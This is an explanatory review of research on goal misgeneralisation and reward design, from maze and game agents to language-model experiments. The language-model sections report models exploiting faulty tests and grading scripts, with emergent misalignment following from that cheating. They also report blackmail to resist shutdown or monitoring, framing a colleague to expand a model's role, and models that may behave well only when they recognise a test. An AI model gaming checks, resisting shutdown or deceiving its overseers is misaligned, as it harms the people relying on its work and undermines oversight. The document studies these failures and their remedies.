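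An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often. According to *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on an ambiguous reward collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin and kept moving right, past it, so the difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more variation reduced it further. In a maze where a mouse looks for cheese, variation helped less. Langosco and colleagues first kept the cheese in the top right corner, then let it appear anywhere in a small region around the corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, probably because a mouse that heads for the corner loses little time if the cheese is only two squares away.

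The agents learned with PPO, a standard algorithm that here trained one network to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate the value of each state. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not there was a coin. It gave the highest value to the spot just before the end wall, but when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases. The two networks had learned different wrong goals from the same correct reward.

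Another game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The agent on the ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge* also got stuck on a means to an end, but its learned reward function rewarded it for standing there, while the agent in the chest game never received reward for collecting keys.

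Short episodes can hide the difference between two goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent that received a reward of 1 for each apple it collected and a penalty of 1 for each collision with the monsters chasing it. It could also pick up shields, which gave no reward but destroyed any monster that ran into it. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always around, so shields were useful throughout. In tests of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes, because its training had included periods without monsters.

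Shah and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralisation" only when the system is still capable of achieving the intended goal. An agent that gets stuck because someone has flipped its view upside down doesn't count, because it is incompetent. "Goal" here describes a pattern of behaviour and doesn't imply that the network represents a goal internally.

### Coloured shapes in a maze

Each of these experiments compares a few goals that the researchers picked in advance. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how agents respond to a whole range of unfamiliar choices and how the order of their training affects those responses.

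The agents saw images of small, randomly generated mazes, each containing a goal object such as a red cross. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for every step before that. The 12 goals combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). The researchers trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one on each of the eight red or black goals. This produced 108 agents, 12 trained in one stage and 96 in two.

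For the tests, the researchers added a fourth colour and two more shapes, which gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran each agent for 100 episodes with each pair and recorded which object it reached first, if any. Training had never required the agents to choose between two objects, so they could have behaved erratically.

To test whether the choices were coherent, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and predicted choices from the scores with the usual formula for paired comparisons. The formula works only if an agent's preferences are consistent with one another. For example, if an agent picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the scores differ by 1 each time, so it should pick A over C about 88% of the time. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest, rotating the held-out quarter. Excluding near-ties,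 the scores identified the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. This figure covers nearly 300 agents, including some that had trained with an extra, worthless object in the maze.

An agent trained on a red cross could have learned to look for red things, crosses, or only red crosses. Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour. Brown and Young attribute this to the agents' convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition and tended to classify objects by shape in earlier studies. Crosses had the strongest influence. Black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. But there were exceptions, such as the agent trained on a red diamond, which strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

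Goals learned in the first stage of training persisted through the second. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross learned to seek crosses, but it kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. The second stage neither rewarded nor penalised these preferences, because its mazes contained no blue objects or diamonds.

Reversing the order of the stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably if the two goals shared a feature, but made little difference if they did not. For example, an agent first trained on a red object of another shape could already find a red cross by looking for red. Training on the red cross then strengthened its preference for red, and it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did.

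### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young's model, latent policy gradients, simulates this process with ten adjustable numbers in place of the network's 4.8 million parameters. It treats an object's value as the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape. If $v$ is the value of the only object in a maze, the agent reaches it with probability

$$p = \frac{e^v}{1+e^v}$$

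Simulated training adjusts the ten numbers to increase $p + \tau h(p)$, where $h(p)$ is the entropy of the outcome. The entropy term stops the value from growing forever, and training settles where the goal's value is $1/\tau$. If a stage with goal $g$ and no other object runs until it settles, the value of any object $x$ changes by

$$\Delta v(x) = \left(\frac{1}{\tau} - v(g)\right)\frac{\phi(x)^\top K\,\phi(g)}{\phi(g)^\top K\,\phi(g)}$$

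Here $\phi$ lists an object's features, and $K$ is a table of how strongly training on one feature affects another. The researchers estimated $K$ and $\tau$ from the agents' choices. The bracketed term is how far the goal's value still has to rise, and the fraction divides that rise according to similarity.

The fitted $\tau$ is 0.698, so each goal's value rises to about 1.43. In $K$, the entry for the effect of crosses on crosses is 8.88, while those for red and diamond are 4.52 and 3.50. If we start all values at zero for simplicity, the formula gives the following results.

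| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

After training on a red diamond, a red cross is already worth 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. The second stage has to add only 0.83, so crosses gain less than they would if training started from scratch. In both two-stage rows, the shape from the first stage ends up with the higher value, even though the second stage never rewarded it. Robert Rescorla's models of animal conditioning predict a similar effect, called blocking, in which an animal learns little about a new signal if an old one already predicts the food.

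The researchers measured the gap between predicted and actual choices as a KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction. They compared the full model with one version that ignores the order of stages and another that uses only the last stage.

| Model | Error on held-out training histories | Error on two-stage agents after fitting only to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 |
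| Ignores the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal odds for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The model predicts the effects of a second stage fairly well without having been fitted to any two-stage agent. What an agent trained on earlier clearly matters. Taking the order of training into account adds little to the model's overall accuracy, though order matters a lot for some pairs of goals. Brown and Young suggest that their model may not yet capture the order effects fully. They trained only one agent per training history, so some of the differences between agents may be due to chance.

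### Choosing levels that expose the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues could fix the CoinRun agent by moving the coin because they knew which wrong goal it had learned. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a method that doesn't require this knowledge. The method searches for levels where the agent's return is far below the best possible.

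Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level distinguishing if a policy that is ideal for the wrong goal can do badly on the intended one. Suppose a mouse is meant to reach the cheese, returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in one training level out of 1,000. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.001 on average. Training is never perfect, and if it tolerates a shortfall of that size, it can end with this policy. If the cheese is usually elsewhere after deployment, the same policy fails most of the time. The researchers proved that training can end with such a policy whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the tolerated shortfall, but their theorem doesn't establish how often it will.

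Minimax-regret training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the smallest regret in its worst level $\theta$:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_\theta\;\big[V^*(\theta) - V_\pi(\theta)\big]$$

where $V^*(\theta)$ is the best possible return in that level. An adversary, the part of the training software that picks levels, searches for high regret. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can keep presenting levels with the cheese elsewhere, however rare they were originally. An ideal policy that can see which level it is in has a regret of 0 everywhere. A policy that comes within 0.001 of this ideal therefore loses at most 0.001 in any level the adversary can choose, and the guarantee carries over to any mixture of those levels after deployment.

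The researchers tested this in three grid worlds. The cheese was usually in the corner in the first and on a dish in the second, and in the third the agent again collected keys and opened chests. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents learned the wrong goal in the corner and chest tasks unless at least about 10% of levels distinguished it from the intended one. In the dish task, about 1% was enough. In the corner task, every regret-based method they tried succeeded at 1%, and some did at lower shares.

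The best results came from an adversary that stored high-regret levels, made edited copies of them, and knew each maze's exact best return because a separate algorithm had solved it. It was robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share the researchers tested, down to one level in 100,000.

Without a solver, the adversary had to use the highest return the agent had achieved in a level to estimate the best possible return. In the chest task, agents seldom got a high return by luck when chests were rare, so the estimate was too low. Levels that exposed the wrong goal therefore seemed to offer little room for improvement. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than ordinary training.

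The adversary also has to be able to reach distinguishing levels. In the main experiments, edits couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so the methods failed when training contained no distinguishing levels. Edits that could do this made it possible to prevent that failure.

Finally, the reward has to be right in the unusual levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards are often wrong in these cases. If Alice's reward had left out lava, an adversary looking for high regret might train the robot on many maps where crossing lava earned the most. Minimax-regret training would teach the robot to follow her reward on those maps, whereas inverse reward design would make the robot doubt it.

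### Whether reward becomes the goal

The rewards in CoinRun fit three goals equally well: getting the coin, reaching the end of the level, and getting reward by any available means. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that training is unlikely to make the third an agent's main goal. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward.

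In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward an AI whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever led the AI to do so, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later the AI finds out what the button does. Since training has never strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of the button, Turner sees no reason why the AI would seize it. The AI might even avoid the button, because pressing it would reinforce button-pressing and leave less rubbish in the bin.

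Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward, in reply to the objection that it selects for agents that earn a lot of reward. Both are selected for equally strongly. For example, if the goal is the only red object in the room, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. People don't make spreading their genes their main aim, even though evolution selected for it.

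Turner later narrowed his claims. In November 2022, he withdrew his general claim that reward reinforces the computations that preceded it, which isn't always true of the algorithms he had in mind. The revised essay says that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations and so shapes the network. In 2023, he added that the essay is about methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly and don't plan ahead with a model of the environment.

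Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on experiments with short clips, replied in the comments that training tends to find policies that earn more reward, and that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more than trying to complete the task. He thought an agent would learn to care about the task instead only if reward matched the task perfectly in practice, which is an extremely strong condition.

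Steven Byrnes defended a weaker version of Turner's claim, arguing that an agent won't necessarily try to maximise reward. An agent's first rewards fit both the goal of maximising reward and the goal of doing the task, so it might come to care about the task. If it later understands how training works, it could avoid situations that would change that goal. Lukas Finnveden found this plausible if the two goals conflict only in extreme cases, such as when an AI can take control of its own reward. He found it less plausible in RLHF, where a system can almost always score a little higher by working out what the human will rate highest.

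The choice of algorithm also matters. The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments. The case for this view is strongest for systems that predict the reward of each plan and carry out the best one. For other systems, it helps to separate optimisation during learning from optimisation in action, as *Two notions of a goal* does. For example, PPO adjusts a network to increase reward, but that doesn't establish what the trained network will pursue.

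The CoinRun agent gives up reward when it runs past the coin, so an agent trained by reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily optimise reward. An experiment by Shah and colleagues shows this more directly. Their agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert, and it could observe the rewards it had received. When they replaced the expert with a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and collected one negative reward after another.

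Neither agent understood that it was being trained, so these results don't test Christiano's argument, which is about systems with a sophisticated understanding of the world. Language models are trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins. Turner wrote in 2022 that he hadn't yet analysed this case, and he has since given up the argument that an agent would learn about reward too late for reward to become a main goal.

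### From mazes to larger systems

The maze and game experiments show that a correct reward and a capable agent aren't enough to produce the intended goal, but they are less useful for predicting which goal a different system will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour outweighed shape, the reverse of Brown and Young's usual result. The two studies used different objects and networks, and the results for agents trained on red diamonds had already shown that the balance depends on the particular colour and shape. If this preference changes from one maze to another, it is weak evidence about what a chatbot will learn from praise for answers that are both accurate and agreeable.

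The remedies also depend on a program being able to generate thousands of mazes and calculate the best route through each. Nobody can calculate the best possible return for a conversation, so a regret-based method for chatbots would have to rely on estimates like those that failed in the chest task.

Brown and Young hope that their model will eventually help explain systems trained in many stages, such as language models. Their agents began with random networks and had at most two stages of training, each with a single goal. Language models are first trained on large amounts of text, and experiments on them can test directly how this earlier training influences which of several equally rewarded policies they learn.

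## Experiments with language models that earn the same reward in different ways

A language model can respond to a prompt in many ways before reinforcement learning starts. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave models two ways to respond and observed which one a reward selected.

The researchers used Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small open model, and a set of multiple-choice questions that each appeared once with label A and once with label B. They wrote example answers for two characters, who both begin by giving their names. "Alice" answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while "Bob" does the reverse. After learning to imitate an equal mix of these examples, the model answered as each character about half the time.

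The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to label A only, rewarding correct answers but not the use of either name. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Averaged over five runs, its accuracy on the same questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to 0 under label B. Training on label B instead reversed the results.

The reward explains why training favoured Alice over Bob, who refuses under label A. It doesn't explain why the model refuses under label B, because a model that answered under both labels would have earned just as much. The original Gemma model did answer under both, and it scored 65.1% on the same test. Reinforcement learning didn't restore this policy because the imitation stage had left the model with little besides Alice and Bob. Barzdukas and colleagues call this process policy selection, in which training changes how often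 a model follows each policy it already has but leaves the policies largely unchanged.

### How an early lead grows

Their mathematical version treats the model as a mixture of fixed policies. Policy $i$ has a weight $w_i$, the probability that the model follows it, and training adjusts a number $\eta_i$ that determines the weight:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}} \qquad \frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar R)$$

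Here $r_i$ is the policy's average reward in training and $\bar R$ is the average reward of the whole mixture. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that the weight of every policy with less than the highest reward shrinks to zero. They also proved that if two policies share the highest reward and one starts with more weight, the ratio of the larger weight to the smaller keeps growing. This happens because the push on each policy is multiplied by $w_i$, so the policy the model already follows more often gets the bigger push.

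Suppose the kitchen robot starts out blocking the door on 20% of days, wiping the counter on 10% and standing idle on 70%. Blocking and wiping both earn 1 at the inspection, and standing idle earns 0. When the robot stands idle on just 1% of days, the equations give 92.5% for blocking and 6.5% for wiping. Since both earn the same reward, the difference comes entirely from how often the robot did each at the start.

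Barzdukas and colleagues leave open how the weight is finally divided among the best policies. In this example, blocking ends up with all of it. The pushes on the three policies always add up to zero, so as the number $\eta$ for idleness falls without limit, $\eta$ for at least one of the others must rise without limit. Since $e^{-\eta}$ for wiping always exceeds $e^{-\eta}$ for blocking by the same positive amount, $\eta$ for wiping cannot rise without limit, so $\eta$ for blocking must.

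The growth of the lead depends on the training algorithm. With a variant called natural gradient ascent, the ratio between equally rewarded policies stays the same, so the robot would end up blocking the door on two days out of three. But the reward doesn't help the household's preferred policy catch up with either algorithm.

In another experiment, a rough check on real training, the researchers taught a model three policies that answer questions marked with years up to 2024, 2025 or 2026, respectively, and refuse later ones. The policies made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the examples. Questions marked 2025 reward the 2025 and 2026 policies equally. After training on these questions, the model followed the 2025 policy 81% of the time, slightly more than the 75% expected if the two policies had kept their original three-to-one ratio. Training on questions marked 2026 then raised the 2026 policy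 to 96%. Accuracy on questions marked 2027 stayed at 0 throughout, which suggests that regularly training a model on recent tasks may not keep it well behaved.

The main result held in other models and in versions without names or labels.

| Model and set-up | Accuracy on rewarded questions | Accuracy on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, labels A and B | 46.4% → 91.8% | 44.3% → 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, labels A and B | 31.4% → 65.0% | 34.5% → 0% |
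| Qwen2.5 1.5B, labels A and B | 38.3% → 79.1% | 38.5% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, two question sets without labels | 17.2% → 34.3% | 36.5% → 0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, English and Chinese reasoning instead of names | 38% → 87% | 55% → 11% |

In the last row, the policy that answered the rewarded questions reasoned in Chinese. The reward depended only on the final answer, but the share of Chinese reasoning on the other questions rose from 40% to 95%.

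These experiments are highly artificial, since the researchers trained the model to refuse under one label and then observed that behaviour. They present the result as proof that such failures can happen, but it does not show how often ordinary training produces a model with such clearly separated policies. They changed the labels, the names and the questions one at a time, but found it hard to change everything at once.

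Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied language models that nobody had prepared in this way. They gave the models text versions of small grid worlds in which the visible reward differs from a hidden score for what the designer wants. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini kept stepping on and off a single arrow tile that gave a reward, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps, although neither had been told the aim. They then trained smaller Qwen models on the visible reward, which widened the gap between the two scores. They attribute this to the models' initial competence, arguing that a model that can already earn reward in one way settles on it before discovering a safer one. The visible reward was also faulty, so the starting model was only part of the problem.

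### Permission to exploit a faulty test

A model's starting associations can also affect what it learns from a rewarded action. In 2025 MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tests also became deceptive and harmful in settings unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. A remedy called inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that permits the unwanted behaviour. The model still learns the behaviour but carries it over less to other settings.

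Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both effects with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They altered the tests for 103 programming problems so that a correct solution would fail, but left weaknesses in the grading that a program could exploit. The instructions described these weaknesses and, in some runs, also said that passing the grading script was the only goal, or that exploiting it would help the developers and counted as good behaviour. As a control, other models trained on a version with the weaknesses fixed. Each condition had five runs. The runs that learned to exploit the tests did so almost 100% of the time by the end.

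The researchers measured misalignment as the average of ten scores. Eight came from an automated auditor, which put each model through 101 scenarios and rated it for faults such as deceiving users or cooperating with harmful requests. The other two were how often a model used blackmail or similar means to stop a new monitoring system, and how often it framed a colleague for a violation to expand its own role.

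Models that had learned the exploits without permission scored higher than before, while those that had learned them with permission scored close to models that had never learned them. Both groups faced the same problems and grading, and both ended up exploiting the grading, so the reward alone can't account for the difference. One plausible explanation is that unauthorised cheating fits the behaviour of an untrustworthy assistant, while authorised cheating also fits that of an obedient one. In terms of policy selection, the instruction changes which of the model's existing characters would produce the rewarded action. The experiment included no analysis of the networks' internals to check this.

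The instruction prevented fairly modest harm. Excluding the monitoring test, which critics consider unrealistic, the average score of the models without permission rose only from 0.265 to 0.298. Jose and Stastny also point to a 2026 replication by Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, which found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models tested. In that study, learning to exploit tests produced misalignment only inconsistently, so there was less misalignment for the prompts to prevent. Inoculation prompting works in some set-ups, but nobody has yet established which features of the model or the training it requires.

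Removing cheating from the training data doesn't necessarily remove the misalignment that comes with it. According to chrisg777's notes on *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues filtered out the examples that contained exploits and trained a model to imitate the rest. This reduced misalignment only slightly. Removing another 1% of examples, which only mentioned the word "hack", reduced it further. Even without exploits, the remaining answers apparently still carried traces of the habits of the model that wrote them.

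The notes also describe an experiment in which the researchers added permission afterwards. They took answers a model had written when told not to cheat, replaced that instruction with one that allowed cheating, and trained on the result. The misalignment still appeared. This suggests that permission may need to be in place when the model writes its answers, since an answer that breaks a rule can differ from one written with permission.

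### Beliefs planted before training

Inoculation prompting requires control over the prompts used in training. Jose and Stastny asked whether a developer could instead train the model beforehand to interpret any later reward for cheating in a harmless way. They generated about 56,000 documents, some 200 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), set in a fictional world where exploiting faulty tests had become a valued way of finding and fixing them. They trained Llama on these documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text, and then ran the same reinforcement learning.

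By most measures, the model adopted the belief. It described exploiting tests more favourably than the original model did, and still did so when an instruction warned that it had learned something false or another model argued against the belief. It also rated its own exploits more favourably.

Reinforcement learning nevertheless made this model more misaligned. The four runs with the planted belief scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five ordinary runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The difference has a p-value of 0.008, the lowest possible when comparing four runs with five. Some of the misalignment was present before reinforcement learning, since the documents alone raised the rate on the monitoring test from about 0 to about 0.9. But even with that test excluded, learning the exploits raised the average from 0.298 to 0.432, four times the rise in the original model. A model with the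 planted belief reached only 0.334 when trained on the repaired problems.

Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and misalignment that they were meant to break. In a second experiment, they used about 19,000 documents to plant a link that the model didn't already have. In these documents, models that exploit tests favour consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their outcomes. After learning to exploit tests, the model gave consequentialist reasons for its moral judgements much more often. Neither the documents alone nor the reinforcement learning alone had this effect. Chloe Li and others had earlier used a similar method to link a taste for certain cheeses to pro-American values.

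These results suggest that it is easier to add an association than to override one a model has learned from a vast amount of ordinary text. However, the two sets of documents also differed in other ways, and both experiments used one model and one set of tasks. A larger or better-written collection might have worked. The results better support the narrower conclusion that asking a model what it thinks of a behaviour is a poor way to predict what it will learn when that behaviour earns a reward.

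### Descriptions of the evaluator

Developers can add context other than permission to a reward. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add a description of who is judging the answer, including the judge's faults. After training, they describe a judge without those faults and hope the model will adapt.

In a 2023 study, Burns and others trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, and the strong models avoided some of the errors in the labels. Systematic errors may be harder to avoid. If a judge always rewards agreement, for example, "agree with the judge" is a simple rule that fits the feedback well, so the model may learn it.

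In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct received a one-digit addition problem and a user's answer, and had to classify the answer as correct or incorrect. The reward depended on the judge's suggestibility $s$, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training.

| User's answer | Model accepts it | Model rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | the larger of 1 and $s$ | 0 |
| Wrong | $s$ | 1 |

If all values of the judge's suggestibility $s$ are equally likely, accepting a wrong answer earns 1 on average, as much as rejecting it. A model that always agrees therefore earns the same average reward as one that always tells the truth. If the model is given a label with the judge's $s$, the best policy is to tell the truth to judges with $s$ below 1 and agree with the others, so the model has to work out whether the sum is right.

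In the test, the label described a judge with no suggestibility, a description that had never appeared in training. The table gives averages over nine runs.

| Training | Wrongly accepted answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Labels in random order | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Random labels didn't help, so the improvement came from the information about the judge in the real labels. But the improvement was unreliable, because in three of the nine runs the model never moved away from its original habit of agreeing. The test was also easier than what the method aims to do in general. Judges with $s$ between 0.5 and 1 already rewarded honesty in training, so the model only had to continue in that direction.

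The other experiment had no good judges in its training data. Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate political texts written from four viewpoints, two progressive and two conservative, and then asked it for an unbiased text. Models trained with correct viewpoint labels were even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with about 50% for models trained with random labels or none. But the original model, given the same request, was even-handed in 82.0% of cases, so the labels made up for less than half of the drop caused by training on biased examples. A model from the same family as the one that wrote the training texts graded the outputs, and the researchers treat the result only as an indication.

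### Reasons alongside examples

Anthropic had to separate the effects of reward from those of the starting model in a real product. According to a summary by ice-ice-bear (2026), its Claude Opus 4 model used blackmail in 96% of trials of a fictional scenario in which it faced a shutdown. Either faulty rewards had encouraged such behaviour, or it came from the model's earlier training on text and the later training had failed to suppress it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause and possible remedies in *Teaching Claude Why*.

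Anthropic now thinks the second explanation accounts for most of the behaviour. According to its *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter post on the same work, nearly all of the alignment training at the time consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. When the researchers ran a scaled-down version of that training on a smaller model, its misalignment rate fell only slightly and then levelled off. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) adds that the company traces the behaviour mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on self-preservation. A model that is polite in chats but ruthless when it can send emails would earn full reward in chat training, much as Alice did under label A.

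The researchers then tried to improve the examples. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training on good responses to scenarios that tempt a model to use blackmail cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%. Adding the ethical reasoning behind the responses to the same examples lowered the rate to 3%. The actions were the same in both sets of examples, so the further drop came from the reasoning.

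Reasons also seem to help a model generalise from less similar examples. In another set of training data, users faced ethical dilemmas and the assistant advised them, so the model was never under threat. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of examples that closely imitated the test. The reasons against blackmail apply to many situations that a rule such as "don't blackmail the engineer" doesn't cover.

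This evidence concerns example answers rather than rewards, and it comes from the company's own tests. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored 0% on the original blackmail test, but a company changes many things between models, so the reasons in those answers may explain only part of the result. Barzdukas and colleagues also cite extensive evidence that advanced models can tell artificial tests from real use, so a model could score 0% by behaving well only when it recognises a test.

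Other attempts to instil good behaviour through text have had mixed results. Jose and Stastny cite work in which Korbak and others at OpenAI trained models on documents about alignment before the usual later stages. The models' scores improved in situations resembling the documents, but the gains disappeared in more realistic situations or after further training in reasoning. The planted belief about cheating failed in a similar way, since the model could state and defend it but didn't generalise accordingly. Anthropic's examples instead attach each reason to a decision the model has to make or advise on. This may be why they generalised better, but no experiment has yet compared the two approaches under the same later rewards.

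## Experiments that change how much behaviour each reward covers

In the experiments so far, language models mostly received one reward per answer. A reward can also cover less, such as a single step of reasoning, or more, such as a whole conversation and what the user does afterwards. Changing what it covers can change what a model learns, even if the task stays the same.

### One score for many steps

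A training method that receives one score at the end of a long episode has to divide the credit among the steps, a problem that researchers call credit assignment. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for language models, solves it crudely. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets an advantage that compares its score $R_i$ with the scores of the whole group:

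$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If four episodes score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both ½, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Every step in an episode gets that episode's advantage, so if the kitchen robot passed the inspection in the first episode but also threw away a good pan, throwing away the pan gets +1 too.

This does less damage over many episodes than a single example suggests. If the robot throws away pans equally often in successful and failed episodes, the +1s and −1s cancel on average, so training neither strengthens the habit nor removes it. But a habit grows if it tends to accompany success, as reasoning in Chinese did in one of the policy selection experiments.

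GRPO also learns nothing from a group in which all scores are equal, since every advantage is then 0. Verma's self-published book on training models with a small budget, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), describes how this stalled a search agent that scored 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Giving partial credit for overlap with the correct answer, measured by F1, made the scores differ. Verma also stopped dividing each episode's advantage by its length, which had weakened the penalty for long failures. With that division, each word of a 1,000-word failure gets a tenth of the penalty that it would get in a 100-word failure.

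### Scoring the steps themselves

A student who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes gets the right answer by a wrong method. The same method turns 13/39 into 1/9, when the correct answer is 1/3. An outcome reward checks only the answer, so it gives the first solution full marks. A process reward scores each step and can penalise the crossing out. In 2022, Uesato and others proposed step-by-step feedback for mathematics problems, and Lightman and others studied it further in 2023.

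Process rewards don't guarantee a sound process if training still adds up the rewards over the whole episode. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that a model then learns steps that look good to the judge and lead to a high final score. If the judge can't see what is wrong with a step, rewarding steps may make the fault harder to detect.

The same question about means and ends arises with agents that use tools. Verma describes two versions of a search agent with equal accuracy. One bases its answers on what it finds with the search tool, while the other ignores the tool and answers from memory. An accuracy reward gives both the same score, but the second will probably fail on questions about facts it never memorised. Verma gives no figures for this pair, so it is an illustration rather than a measured result.

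To encourage searching, Verma added four terms to the F1 score. One rewarded answers that the retrieved passages supported, and the others penalised excessive searches, repeated queries and malformed commands. The agent still received a single score per episode, and it could earn points from the added terms without answering correctly. Between training steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50, but the average share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

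Verma's remedy was to make the behaviour terms count only to the extent that the answer is correct. If $B$ is the sum of the four terms, the new reward is

$$R = F_1 + \frac{F_1}{1+e^{-F_1}}\,B$$

Suppose a wrong answer with tidy citations has $B = 0.8$, and a half-right answer with $F_1 = 0.5$ has $B = 0.2$. Simple addition gives 0.8 to the first and 0.7 to the second. Under the new formula, the wrong answer gets 0 and the half-right one gets $0.5 + 0.31 \times 0.2 = 0.56$. The fraction also removes the penalties when an answer is completely wrong, so a failed episode gets the same reward however many pointless searches it contains.

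The evidence for this remedy is suggestive. The agent with simple addition collapsed around step 1,300, but another run without the new formula did worse without collapsing, so simple addition can't be the only cause of the collapse. Verma also reports averages of 30.8% and 23.1% from two evaluations of one later model, and doesn't resolve the conflict in the book. That gap is larger than the fall from 26.8% to 19.9%, so the fall means little unless both of its figures came from the same evaluation.

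One of the agent's largest improvements came from longer episodes. Some questions require a second search that depends on the first, but the agent was running out of turns before it could make one, so the reward couldn't reinforce it. Allowing four turns raised accuracy on such questions by about 15 percentage points.

### Teaching a principle at every step

Yang (2026), in *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"*, argues that designers make learning harder when they compress what they know about good behaviour into one number for the agent to decode. The proposed alternative gives the agent a principle, such as "slow down as you approach the ground". The designer picks a quantity that the agent's actions affect directly, such as its speed, and a rule for what that quantity should be in each state. If the quantity is $q$ before an action and $q'$ after it, and its recommended value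 is $\tilde q$, the action scores

$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tilde q - q)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\tilde q - q')^2$$

Suppose a spacecraft is falling at 3 metres per second where the recommended speed is 1. Firing the engine slows it to 2 and scores $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$. Letting it speed up to 4 scores $2 - 4.5 = -2.5$. The method evaluates each action by this score alone, as if the discount factor were 0, so any planning ahead has to be built into the recommended speeds.

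Yang tested the method on three simulated control tasks: steering through gaps, landing a spacecraft and moving a robot arm to a target. The table compares the method's success rates with those of PPO, which received either the task's usual reward or the same step scores added up over time.

| Task | Step scores taken singly | PPO, usual reward | PPO, step scores added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps, strong wind | 100% | 99.8% | 96.0% |
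| Landing, no wind | 100% | 98.8% | 0.1% |
| Landing, wind | 84.6% | 81.2% | 0.0% |
| Robot arm, standard | 99.2% | 68.2% | 0.9% |
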